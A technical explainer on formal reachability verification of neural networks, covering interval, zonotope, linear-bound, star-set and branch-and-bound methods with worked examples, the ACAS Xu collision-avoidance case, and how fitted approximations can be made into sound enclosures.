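# Reachability verification of neural networks and the use of fitted approximations within it

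## What does reachability verification of a neural network prove?

Reachability verification is a family of methods for proving that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A program called a verifier computes a region that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the region contains no forbidden output, the network meets the requirement on the whole set, even when the set is infinite. Interest in such proofs comes mostly from uses where one wrong output can do harm, such as driving, flying and medical diagnosis.

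Finding the exact region usually takes too much computation because a network contains many nonlinear functions, so verifiers replace these with simpler ones. Some replacements come from algebra. Others come from supervised learning, which fits a simpler function to samples of the original. Analysing the fitted function may not give a proof, even if the fit is excellent.

Testing gives a weaker result than verification. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that networks are usually tested on finitely many inputs, which cannot guarantee their behaviour on the rest. Falsification is a more directed search for an input that breaks the property. It is good at finding bugs, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, but it also gives weaker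 guarantees than verification, because a search that finds nothing may have stopped too early.

### Networks, input sets and output sets

A feedforward network computes its output in a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a nonlinear activation function to every entry. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

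z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input x and the last z is the output. The most common activation in this field is ReLU, which is max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without activation functions the layers would collapse into a single linear map and verification would be easy.

Reachability verification proves that a whole network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of allowed outputs. The set of outputs the network produces on X is called the image, f(X), and the property holds if f(X) lies inside Y. Since f(X) is hard to compute, a verifier instead computes an enclosure, which is a set R that is certain to contain f(X) and probably contains some other points too. If R lies inside Y, then so does f(X), which proves the property. The difficulty is in making R small enough to fit inside Y while ensuring that it contains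 f(X).

### A robustness proof

The standard example is adversarial robustness. A tiny change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. To rule this out for one image x0, we define the input set as every image in which each pixel differs from x0 by at most ε. The network scores each class and predicts the class with the highest score, so the allowed outputs are those in which the correct class scores higher than every other class.

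In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) check this by reducing the enclosure to one interval per class. The lower end of the correct class's interval must exceed the upper end of every other interval. Suppose the image is a stop sign, the score for "stop" lies between 2.1 and 3.0 on the whole input set, and no other class scores above 1.7. Then the network classifies every image in the set as a stop sign, because 2.1 is greater than 1.7.

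If a rival's interval reached 2.4, the check would fail, but this would not prove that an adversarial image exists. The network might score "stop" at 2.1 on one image and the rival at 2.4 on a different one. The intervals may also be wider than the range of scores the network can produce.

Even a successful check covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Singh and colleagues call this a local property, and contrast it with global properties, which do not depend on a chosen test input. Global properties give stronger guarantees but are hard to write down for images, since a single pixel has no clear meaning. Robustness alone also does not show that a classifier is good, since one that assigns the same label to every input is perfectly robust.

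### When the enclosure touches the forbidden region

A very small network shows why an overlap is inconclusive. It has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them, so it computes the absolute value of x. For inputs between −1 and 1, its output set is the interval from 0 to 1.

Bounding each neuron separately puts both hidden values between 0 and 1, so the interval from 0 to 2 is a correct enclosure of their sum. The property "the output never exceeds 1.5" is true, but this enclosure can't prove it because it extends past 1.5. An output of 1.8 would be a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists only in the approximation. The property "the output never exceeds 0.8" is false, as x = 1 shows. The enclosure overlaps the forbidden region in both cases, so we can't tell from the overlap alone whether a property is true.

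A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Liu and colleagues survey only sound methods, many of which are incomplete. A reachability method in their survey returns "violated" whenever its enclosure does not fit inside the allowed set, even if the true output set does. "Violated" from an incomplete verifier therefore means only "not proved", unless the verifier also gives an actual input that violates the property.

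A verifier can often resolve an inconclusive result by splitting the input set. On the inputs from 0 to 1, the second neuron of the small network is always zero, and the enclosure shrinks to the interval from 0 to 1. The enclosure shrinks to the same interval on the inputs from −1 to 0. Since both halves satisfy "never exceeds 1.5", the whole set does too.

### How hard is an exact answer?

For a ReLU network, enough splitting always produces an exact answer, because each neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero, and the network is linear once a case fixes which neurons do which. But n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every instance.

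The claim was correct, but its proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Their theorem applies to networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, when the input conditions and the output conditions are each a list of linear inequalities, all of which must hold. The question is whether some input that meets the input conditions leads to an output that meets the output conditions. A verifier uses the output conditions to describe the forbidden region, so a "yes" answer means that a violation exists.

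One gap was in how to check a solution. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an offending input and run the network on it, but did not explain why such an input should have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of its activation function each neuron is on. This leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, and it follows that if any offending input exists, one with a manageable number of digits does too.

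The other gap was in the hardness proof. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network, so it must restrict real-valued inputs to 0 or 1, but the original construction also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

They also showed that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. The difficulty depends on the number of piecewise linear neurons, and with a fixed limit on that number the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

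Proving that a property holds is the complementary task of showing that no offending input exists. Sälzer and Lange classify this task as co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. One offending input is enough to refute a property, and anyone can check it by running the network, while a proof may have to account for a very large number of cases. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and does not cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

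### Approximating the set or the function

Finding the exact output set takes so much computation that most verifiers instead find a larger set that encloses it. Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this, based on what the verifier simplifies at each nonlinear step.

In set approximation, the verifier applies the true activation function and then encloses the result in a convenient shape, such as a box. This method produced the interval from 0 to 2. AI2, an early verifier, uses a more refined version that cuts the set into pieces on which ReLU is linear, applies ReLU to each piece, and encloses the results in one larger shape.

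In function approximation, the verifier replaces the activation function with two linear functions, one below it and one above it, and sends the set through those. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These upper limits add up to 1 because x cancels. Both neurons' outputs are at least 0, so the enclosure is the interval from 0 to 1, which is the true output set. This proves the property "never exceeds 1.5" without any splitting.

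Unlike the box, the lines accounted for the fact that the two neurons cannot both be large at once. The lines will not always work this well, and they are valid only while x stays between −1 and 1, so the verifier needs limits on each neuron's input before it can draw them.

### What a fit leaves open

Supervised approximation is another way to replace a function. It computes the function's true outputs at chosen inputs, then adjusts the coefficients of a simpler function until it closely matches those outputs. The function being replaced might be a single activation, a whole network, or a physical system that a network controls. A fitted function that replaces a whole network or a physical system is usually called a surrogate.

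The lines in the previous example lie above ReLU by construction, but between the samples, a fitted curve can pass above the true function, below it, or both.

The absolute-value network from earlier outputs 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and the curve x² fits all three samples exactly. Suppose the property to verify is that the output stays below 0.3 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. On that range x² peaks at 0.25, so an analysis of the fitted curve would report that the property holds, even though the network violates it by outputting 0.5 at the input 0.5.

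The problem is the residual, the difference between the true function and its approximation at a given input. It is zero at every sample but reaches 0.25 halfway between samples. A proof needs an error bound, which is a proved limit on the residual over the entire region. With the bound "the network exceeds x² by at most 0.25", the possible outputs go up to 0.5, so the verifier correctly does not prove the property.

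The basic difficulty with every use of fitted approximations in verification is that fitting controls the error only at the samples, while a proof needs a limit on it everywhere. More samples leave smaller gaps between them, but limiting the error within those gaps takes some further fact about the function, such as a limit on how steeply it can change. Random sampling can support a different but useful kind of guarantee, a statement that holds with high probability.

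### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the best-known test case in the field, was itself produced by fitting. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the headings and speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, and strong right turn.

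Its developers first stored the scores in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how neural networks trained to approximate the table could replace it. According to Katz and colleagues, 45 networks replace the table and together need less than 3 megabytes. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

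Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still leaves gaps between the encounters. Katz and colleagues went after the gaps with Reluplex, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied. Reluplex does not draw the output set. It searches for an input that leads to a forbidden output, and if it establishes that there is none, the conclusion is the same: the output set avoids the forbidden region. (The implementation used floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues stop short of claiming strict soundness for it.)

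They proved for 42 networks that an intruder directly ahead, under the conditions they specified, never produces a "clear of conflict" advisory. They also proved for 41 networks that the "clear of conflict" score stays within a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower, but the verification timed out on the other 4. Because the inputs are distances and speeds rather than pixels, the properties could cover whole regions of flight conditions.

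The property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option for a distant, slow intruder failed on 35 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so verification had correctly found violations of a property that was too strict. In another case, with large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

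That disagreement shows that a proof about the networks need not hold for the table. If a network provably never gives a certain advisory in some region, the table might still give it there. Likewise, assurance built up for the table does not automatically apply to the networks. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation, which is good evidence about the simulated encounters, but those are only samples. Transferring a proof between the table and a network would require a bound on the error between them. The table is finite, so one could in principle compute the error at every entry, but between entries the error depends on the rule used to fill in values.

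This matters less for an aircraft that carries the networks and no table, since the proofs concern the software the aircraft will run. But they cover only one evaluation of that software at a time. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following the advisories keeps two moving aircraft apart, which involves a closed loop where each advisory changes the next input.

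## How are the outputs bounded layer by layer?

A layer-by-layer verifier carries the input set through the network one step at a time. Each layer has an affine step, which applies the weights and biases, and an activation step, here ReLU. Methods differ in the kind of set they carry, which determines how much information they keep about which neuron values can occur together.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the differences. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The affine step computes their sum, s = x1 + x2, and their difference, d = x1 − x2. ReLU turns these into h1 = max(0, s) and h2 = max(0, d), and the output is y = h1 + h2.

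The true output set is the interval [0, 2]. If s and d are both positive, y = s + d = 2x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2, and if neither is positive, y is 0. Although s and d can each reach 2, they can't do so together, because s = 2 requires x1 = x2 = 1, which makes d zero. Most of the error in what follows comes from losing some of this dependence between s and d.

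### Intervals

The simplest method stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, which encloses the layer's possible values in a box. If the box has centre c and half-widths r, the affine step gives a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of the weight matrix W. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

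In the example, s and d each have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU maps this interval to [0, 2], and adding the two resulting intervals gives [0, 4] for y.

Intervals lose every dependency between neurons in the same layer, so the upper limit on y here is twice the true one, even though every limit on s, d, h1 and h2 is exact. The possible pairs (s, d) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box around that diamond has twice its area and includes the impossible pair (2, 2), which gives the limit of 4.

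Interval bounds are loose, but they take very little compute and can still be useful in training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites work that trained networks using interval bounds and, with careful tuning, reached the best verified accuracy at the time.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of these dependencies by writing every neuron in terms of shared parameters. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, it is the set of points

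c + r_1α_1 + r_2α_2 + … + r_lα_l,

where c is the centre, the vectors r_i are the generators, and each parameter α_i ranges over [−1, 1]. The affine step replaces c with Wc + b and each r_i with Wr_i. This is exact. In the example x1 = α_1 and x2 = α_2, so s = α_1 + α_2 and d = α_1 − α_2, which describes the diamond perfectly.

ReLU is harder. If a neuron's input z has limits l and u with l ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0 the output is zero. The difficult case is l < 0 < u, when the neuron is undecided (the literature usually says "unstable"). The graph of ReLU then has a bend, which a zonotope cannot follow, so the standard method encloses the graph between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. The neuron's output becomes

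λz + μ + με, with μ = −λl/2,

where ε is a new parameter in [−1, 1] that covers the gap between the lines.

For limits of −2 and 2, both λ and μ equal ½. The steps for the example are:

- h1 = ½s + ½ + ½ε_1
- h2 = ½d + ½ + ½ε_2
- y = ½(s + d) + 1 + ½ε_1 + ½ε_2 = α_1 + 1 + ½ε_1 + ½ε_2

The parameter α_2 has cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. The remaining terms add or subtract at most 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so y lies in [−1, 3].

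Compared with the interval result, the upper limit has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower limit has worsened from 0 to −1. A sum of two ReLUs is never negative, and the −1 appears only because the lower line falls below zero when z is negative. A verifier can run both methods and keep the overlap, [0, 3].

What the zonotope loses is the connection between the errors. It treats ε_1 and ε_2 as independent, so both neurons can sit on their upper lines at once. In reality h1 touches its upper line only when s is 2 or −2, and h2 only when d is 2 or −2, and no input does both. (Polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of parameters, can follow some curved relationships.)

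### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The two lines need not be parallel. According to Salman and colleagues, the verifiers Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use parallel lines, while CROWN and DeepPoly drop this restriction and get better results. CROWN and DeepPoly give each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of the previous layer.

The upper line for an undecided ReLU is the same as before, u(z − l)/(u − l). For the lower line, Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, describe a widely used rule, which is to use the line 0 if −l ≥ u and the line z otherwise. The aim is to keep the region between the upper and lower lines small. Its area is u(u − l)/2 with the line 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with the line z, so the rule gives the smaller area. In the example the two areas are equal, and the rule gives the line 0. Other activation functions need their own lines.

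The verifier then works backwards from the output, a procedure called back-substitution. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. In both cases, it replaces each affine neuron with its own formula. The verifier repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, and only then substitutes the numerical bounds on those inputs.

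For the upper bound in the example:

- h1 ≤ ½s + 1 and h2 ≤ ½d + 1
- y ≤ ½s + ½d + 2
- y ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2
- y ≤ 3, since x1 is at most 1

Both lower lines are 0, so y ≥ 0 and the result is [0, 3]. If the verifier had substituted h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 immediately, the upper bound would have been 4 again, because x2 cancels only while the bounds are still formulas.

Any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would also be sound. A slope of ½ gives y ≥ x1 ≥ −1, the same bound as the zonotope, and a slope of 1 gives y ≥ 2x1 ≥ −2. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Paulsen and Wang note that choosing lines to minimise the final output range would involve every neuron, which is impractical, so verifiers usually use lines that are tight around each neuron separately instead.

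Back-substitution has to run for every hidden neuron as well as the output, because the lines depend on l and u. A loose limit in an early layer moves the lines in the next layer further apart, and the error can build up with depth.

### Star sets

The lower limits h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are both true, and a star set can hold both, whereas DeepPoly has to choose one. A star set uses the same formula as a zonotope, but its parameters satisfy an arbitrary list of linear inequalities instead of each ranging over [−1, 1]. The affine step changes the centre and generators as it does for a zonotope and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

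Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, set out the relaxed ReLU step. For each undecided neuron, the verifier discards the old value z, adds one new parameter to stand for the output, and adds three inequalities:

- α_new ≥ 0
- α_new ≥ z
- α_new ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together these describe a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

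In the example, let α_3 be the output of the neuron with input s and α_4 the output of the neuron with input d. The upper inequalities are α_3 ≤ ½(α_1 + α_2) + 1 and α_4 ≤ ½(α_1 − α_2) + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ α_1 + 2 ≤ 3, and the lower inequalities give y ≥ 0, so the range is again [0, 3]. The star contains a point with y = 3, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with both outputs equal to 3/2, but the network itself gives h1 = h2 = 1 and y = 2 on that input.

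The extra inequality makes no difference for y, but it does for other outputs of the same neurons. For example, 2h1 − s equals |s|, so it is never negative. The lower line 0 alone gives a lower bound of −s, which can be −2, and the lower line z alone gives s, which can also be −2. The star set uses both inequalities and gives the correct minimum of 0.

Star sets take more computation than zonotopes. A zonotope's limits are found by adding up absolute values, while each limit of a star set requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The star set also gains a parameter at every undecided neuron, so the programs get larger as it passes through the network.

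### Splitting at every undecided neuron

Star sets also allow an exact ReLU step. At an undecided neuron, the verifier splits the star into a part with z < 0 and a part with z ≥ 0. It sets the neuron's value to zero in the negative part and leaves the other part unchanged. Both parts are still stars, and the verifier carries each through the rest of the network.

The example produces four stars:

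| Sign of s | Sign of d | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 | y = 2x1 | 2 |
| s ≥ 0 | d < 0 | y = x1 + x2 | just under 2 |
| s < 0 | d ≥ 0 | y = x1 − x2 | just under 2 |
| s < 0 | d < 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

Their union is the true output set, [0, 2]. If an exact star overlaps the forbidden region, the violation is real, and the parameters of any point in the overlap give an input that causes it. An overlap with a relaxed star doesn't guarantee such an input, as the spurious 3 above shows.

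Each undecided neuron can cut every existing piece in two, so n of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. A network in which n inputs each feed their own ReLU reaches this number, because every combination of signs occurs. With 300 such neurons, the number in each ACAS Xu network, the count would have 91 digits.

Many combinations of active and inactive neurons are usually impossible. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so a first layer with two inputs and three neurons produces at most seven of the eight possible pieces. A verifier drops the empty pieces, and it doesn't split a piece for a neuron whose input cannot change sign there. This can save a lot of work, but Antal and colleagues still find that the exponential growth in stars limits the exact algorithm.

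### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one formula. It adds to a zonotope binary parameters, which can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that the parameters must satisfy. Each setting of the binary parameters gives one convex piece, so a formula with n binary parameters can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces without listing them.

For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 2, write z = p − q and let the output be p, where p and q both lie in [0, 2]. Then add a binary parameter t with the conditions p ≤ 1 + t and q ≤ 1 − t. If t = 1, then q must be 0, so the output equals z. If t = −1, then p must be 0, and so is the output. This describes ReLU exactly, including the bend. (A few extra parameters turn the inequalities into the equations that the definition requires.)

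The example needs two binary parameters, one per undecided neuron, and the set gives [0, 2]. The formula is compact, but finding its largest output still requires searching over the settings of t. In the worst case, the work of querying the set is therefore exponential, even though the size of the set no longer is.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) let the user limit this work by setting a maximum number of binary parameters. Their method ranks the undecided ReLUs in all layers by the area of their triangles and relaxes enough of them to stay within that maximum. The limits l and u come from CROWN. If no ReLUs are relaxed, the result is exact.

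Precision does not always improve steadily as the limit rises. In the example, if s keeps its binary parameter and d gets a triangle, the upper bound on y is still 3. This bound is reached at x1 = x2 = 1, where h1 is correctly 2 but the triangle allows h2 to be 1. The bound falls to 2 only when d keeps its binary parameter too.

### Branch and bound

Exact splitting cuts at every undecided neuron, whether or not the property depends on it. Branch and bound starts with a cheap relaxation and splits only where that fails. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe the procedure:

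1. Bound the output on the current piece. If the bound proves the property, the piece is finished.
2. Otherwise, take the input that the relaxation offers as a counterexample and run the real network on it. If the violation is real, the property is false and the search ends.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, split the piece in two and repeat.

Suppose the property to verify is that the output y never exceeds 2.5. Linear bounds only show that y ≤ 3, with the worst case at x1 = 1. The network actually outputs 2 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the verifier splits the problem, for example by cutting the range of x1 at 0.

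When x1 is between 0 and 1, both s and d lie in [−1, 2]. The upper line is now 2(z + 1)/3, so

y ≤ ⅔(s + 1) + ⅔(d + 1) = (4x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 8/3.

When x1 is between −1 and 0, both lie in [−2, 1] and the upper line is (z + 2)/3, so

y ≤ ⅓(s + 2) + ⅓(d + 2) = (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3.

The bound for the whole input set is the larger of the two halves' bounds, so the split has lowered it from 3 to 8/3. The property is proved on the half with negative x1, since 4/3 is below 2.5. The other half's bound of 8/3 is still too high, so the verifier splits that half again at x1 = ½. The same calculation gives 1.8 for x1 between 0 and ½, and 2.4 for x1 between ½ and 1, which proves the property with three pieces. Both neurons are still undecided on all three pieces, so the bounds improved only because narrower limits on s and d make smaller triangles.

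The verifier can also split on the sign of a neuron's input, as Fukuda and colleagues do. Splitting at s = 0 gives a bound of 2 where s is negative, but the bound stays at 3 where s is positive. Splitting the positive part again at d = 0 fixes the sign of both neurons' inputs, and the bound becomes exactly 2. This also takes three pieces.

The two ways of splitting differ more when the property is tight. Splitting on neurons proves that y never exceeds 2 using the same three pieces, but splitting on inputs never completes the proof. However small the pieces get, the one containing the corner x1 = x2 = 1 includes both positive and negative values of d, so its triangle has some height and the bound stays slightly above 2.

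The order in which pieces are searched also affects how quickly verification finishes. Fukuda and colleagues rank pieces by how likely they are to contain a real counterexample, based on how many times each piece has been split and how badly its bound fails. On 552 problems, their method was up to 15.2 times faster than the existing verifiers they compared it with for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), and up to 24.7 times faster for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). This kind of ordering helps most when the property is false, because proving a true property requires finishing every piece regardless of order.

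### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

Without splitting, zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets all gave an upper bound of 3, and no other choice of lines would have lowered it. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of ReLU, so any method that encloses each neuron's input and output in a separate convex region must allow everything the triangles allow, including y = 3.

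Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that it also applies to a family of verifiers that work on the dual problem, a reformulation of the same optimisation that had seemed like it might do better. To measure how much the barrier matters, they solved the triangle relaxation to optimality, including when computing the bounds on every hidden neuron. This took more than 22 CPU-years.

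One test network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples from MNIST. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the network was already wrong or was fooled by an attack on 15.86% of test images, so the true share of images it could get wrong was at least that high. A fast triangle-based method proved only that this share was at most 71.34%, and the optimal triangle relaxation lowered the bound to 61.59%. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit put the share between 16.25% and 34.37%. Most of the gap between the fast method's bound and the true share therefore came from the triangle relaxation itself, not from the shortcuts that fast verifiers take in solving it.

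The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, but it is much less of a problem for networks trained with the relaxation in mind. For one such network of the same size, with the same allowed change, the true share was 14.45% and the optimal triangle bound was 17.24%.

Rewriting the network doesn't always remove this looseness. The maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), but the triangle relaxation then gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader, Mueller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

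### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can get tighter bounds by using the limits on each of a neuron's inputs. The triangle for h1 uses only the range of their sum, s. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 can't exceed 1 + x2, and likewise it can't exceed 1 + x1. The triangle's upper line, 1 + ½(x1 + x2), is the average of these two bounds. Similarly, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum.

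In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) built verifiers on inequalities of this kind. Each inequality still bounds the output of a single neuron, but it uses the neuron's individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In their experiments, their fast algorithm beat the best result possible for any method limited by the barrier.

Another response is to enclose several neurons in one convex region. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains a method called k-ReLU, which handles up to k undecided neurons jointly. For the two neurons of the example, a joint region can include the inequality

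h1 + h2 ≤ ½(s + d) + 1.

The inequality holds with equality at all four corners of the diamond of possible pairs (s, d). Its right-hand side is x1 + 1, so y is at most 2. The separate triangles give only the weaker bound x1 + 2.

This works only because the verifier uses the fact that the pairs form a diamond. If it had kept only the box around them, the joint region would have to include s = d = 2, where h1 + h2 is 4, and the inequality would be false. Relaxing neurons jointly over a box is no tighter than using the separate triangles. In one comparison in the primer, k-ReLU certified 506 input regions, while a single-neuron verifier certified 316.

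Even the tightest joint relaxation of each layer is incomplete, and its error can be arbitrarily large. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for a verifier that encloses all the neurons of each layer in the smallest possible convex region, which takes too much computation for any practical tool.

Their proof uses a small network. For one input x between −1 and 1, the first layer computes u1 = x + 1 and u2 = max(0, x). As x increases, the point (u1, u2) moves along a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). A convex region that contains both ends of the path must also contain their midpoint, (1, ½), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes 2|u1 − 1| + 2|u2 − ½|, which is at least 1 everywhere on the path but 0 at the midpoint. The verifier's lower bound is therefore 0, although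 the true minimum is 1. Larger weights in the last layer can make this gap arbitrarily large.

Enclosing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem unless the region covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two halves of the example are too far apart for one region to cover both. Covering the whole network would give exact bounds but amounts to solving the original verification problem.

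A complete verifier therefore needs something besides convex relaxation, such as splitting, and joint relaxation can reduce the amount of splitting. Mao and colleagues compared how many pieces branch and bound needs to guarantee exact bounds. With the triangle relaxation, it guarantees exactness only once every neuron is decided, which takes all four pieces in the two-neuron example. With the best joint relaxation, it can stop as soon as the set of possible values is convex after every layer. In the example, the pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is convex, so one piece is enough.

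The joint relaxation provably never needs more pieces than the triangle relaxation does, and there is a network for which it needs exponentially fewer. The total running time may still be longer because each piece is harder to bound. Antal and colleagues point out that multi-neuron relaxations often add an exponential number of constraints.

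## How does a fitted curve become a sound enclosure?

A curve fitted to samples can be part of a proof if the verifier works out how far the curve can be from the true function and widens its result by that much. The verifier can skip this step for the straight lines that enclose ReLU, because they are correct by construction.

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, built a verifier on this idea. It goes through the network layer by layer and takes three steps at each neuron with activation function μ:

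1. Fit: find limits l and u on the neuron's input, and choose a simple function g that is close to μ between them.
2. Bound: find two numbers that the residual μ(x) − g(x) stays between for every x from l to u.
3. Add: send the set of inputs through g, and add the interval between those two numbers to the result.

The result contains every true output because μ(x) always equals g(x) plus the residual. This holds however g was chosen. With g = 0, for example, the residual for ReLU is ReLU itself, and the method reduces to interval bounds. The quality of the fit determines only how tight the enclosure is. Soundness depends on the error bound, so even an excellent fit can't compensate for a mistake in the second step.

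The limits l and u must be correct too, as they must for straight lines.

### ReLU between −1 and 1

For an input between −1 and 1, the zonotope method from the previous section uses the line ½x + ¼. The residual ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, so the error interval has width 0.5.

Kochdumper and colleagues use quadratics instead. One of their options for ReLU is a formula that needs no samples. It gives the parabola that is zero and flat at l and passes through the point (u, u), which simplifies to

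g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)².

Between −1 and 1, this is (x + 1)²/4. The residual is −(x + 1)²/4 when x is negative and −(x − 1)²/4 when x is positive. Both expressions stay between −0.25 and 0, so the width is 0.25, half that of the zonotope.

Their other option is polynomial regression. It evaluates the activation function at 10 evenly spaced inputs and chooses the coefficients of g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that minimise the average squared difference at those inputs. This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution by matrix algebra. If the samples include both ends of the interval, the result is approximately

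g(x) = 0.426x² + 0.5x + 0.104.

The verifier can bound the error of this curve exactly. On each side of zero, ReLU is a straight line, so the residual is a parabola whose extremes can only occur at the ends of that side or where its slope is zero. The residual is −0.030 at x = ±1, −0.104 at x = 0, and 0.043 at x = ±0.587, so it lies between −0.104 and 0.043.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives another formula for approximating ReLU on intervals where neither end is more than twice as far from zero as the other. Between −1 and 1, the formula is ½x² + ½x, which never exceeds ReLU and is at most 0.125 below it.

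| Approximation on [−1, 1] | Range of the residual | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ½x + ¼ (zonotope) | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (x + 1)²/4 | −0.25 to 0 | 0.25 |
| Least squares, 10 samples | −0.104 to 0.043 | 0.147 |
| ½x² + ½x | 0 to 0.125 | 0.125 |

### Average error and worst-case error

Least squares makes the average error small, but the enclosure depends on the largest error. As the number of samples grows, the fitted curve approaches (15x² + 16x + 3)/32, which has the smallest root-mean-square error of any quadratic on this interval, about 0.036. At x = 0, however, its error is 3/32, or about 0.094.

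Moving the quadratic of Trapiello and colleagues up by 1/16 makes its largest error the same in both directions, 0.0625. Its root-mean-square error is then about 0.043, higher than the previous curve's, but its error interval is narrower.

A more serious problem with judging a fit at its samples is that the error can be larger between them. The 10-sample curve is off by at most 0.054 at the samples, but its largest error is 0.104, at x = 0, halfway between two of them. If a verifier used the largest sampled error as its bound, its lower bound on the neuron's output at x = 0 would be 0.05. The true output is 0, so the supposed enclosure would exclude it and could lead to a false proof.

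### Why samples need a limit on the slope

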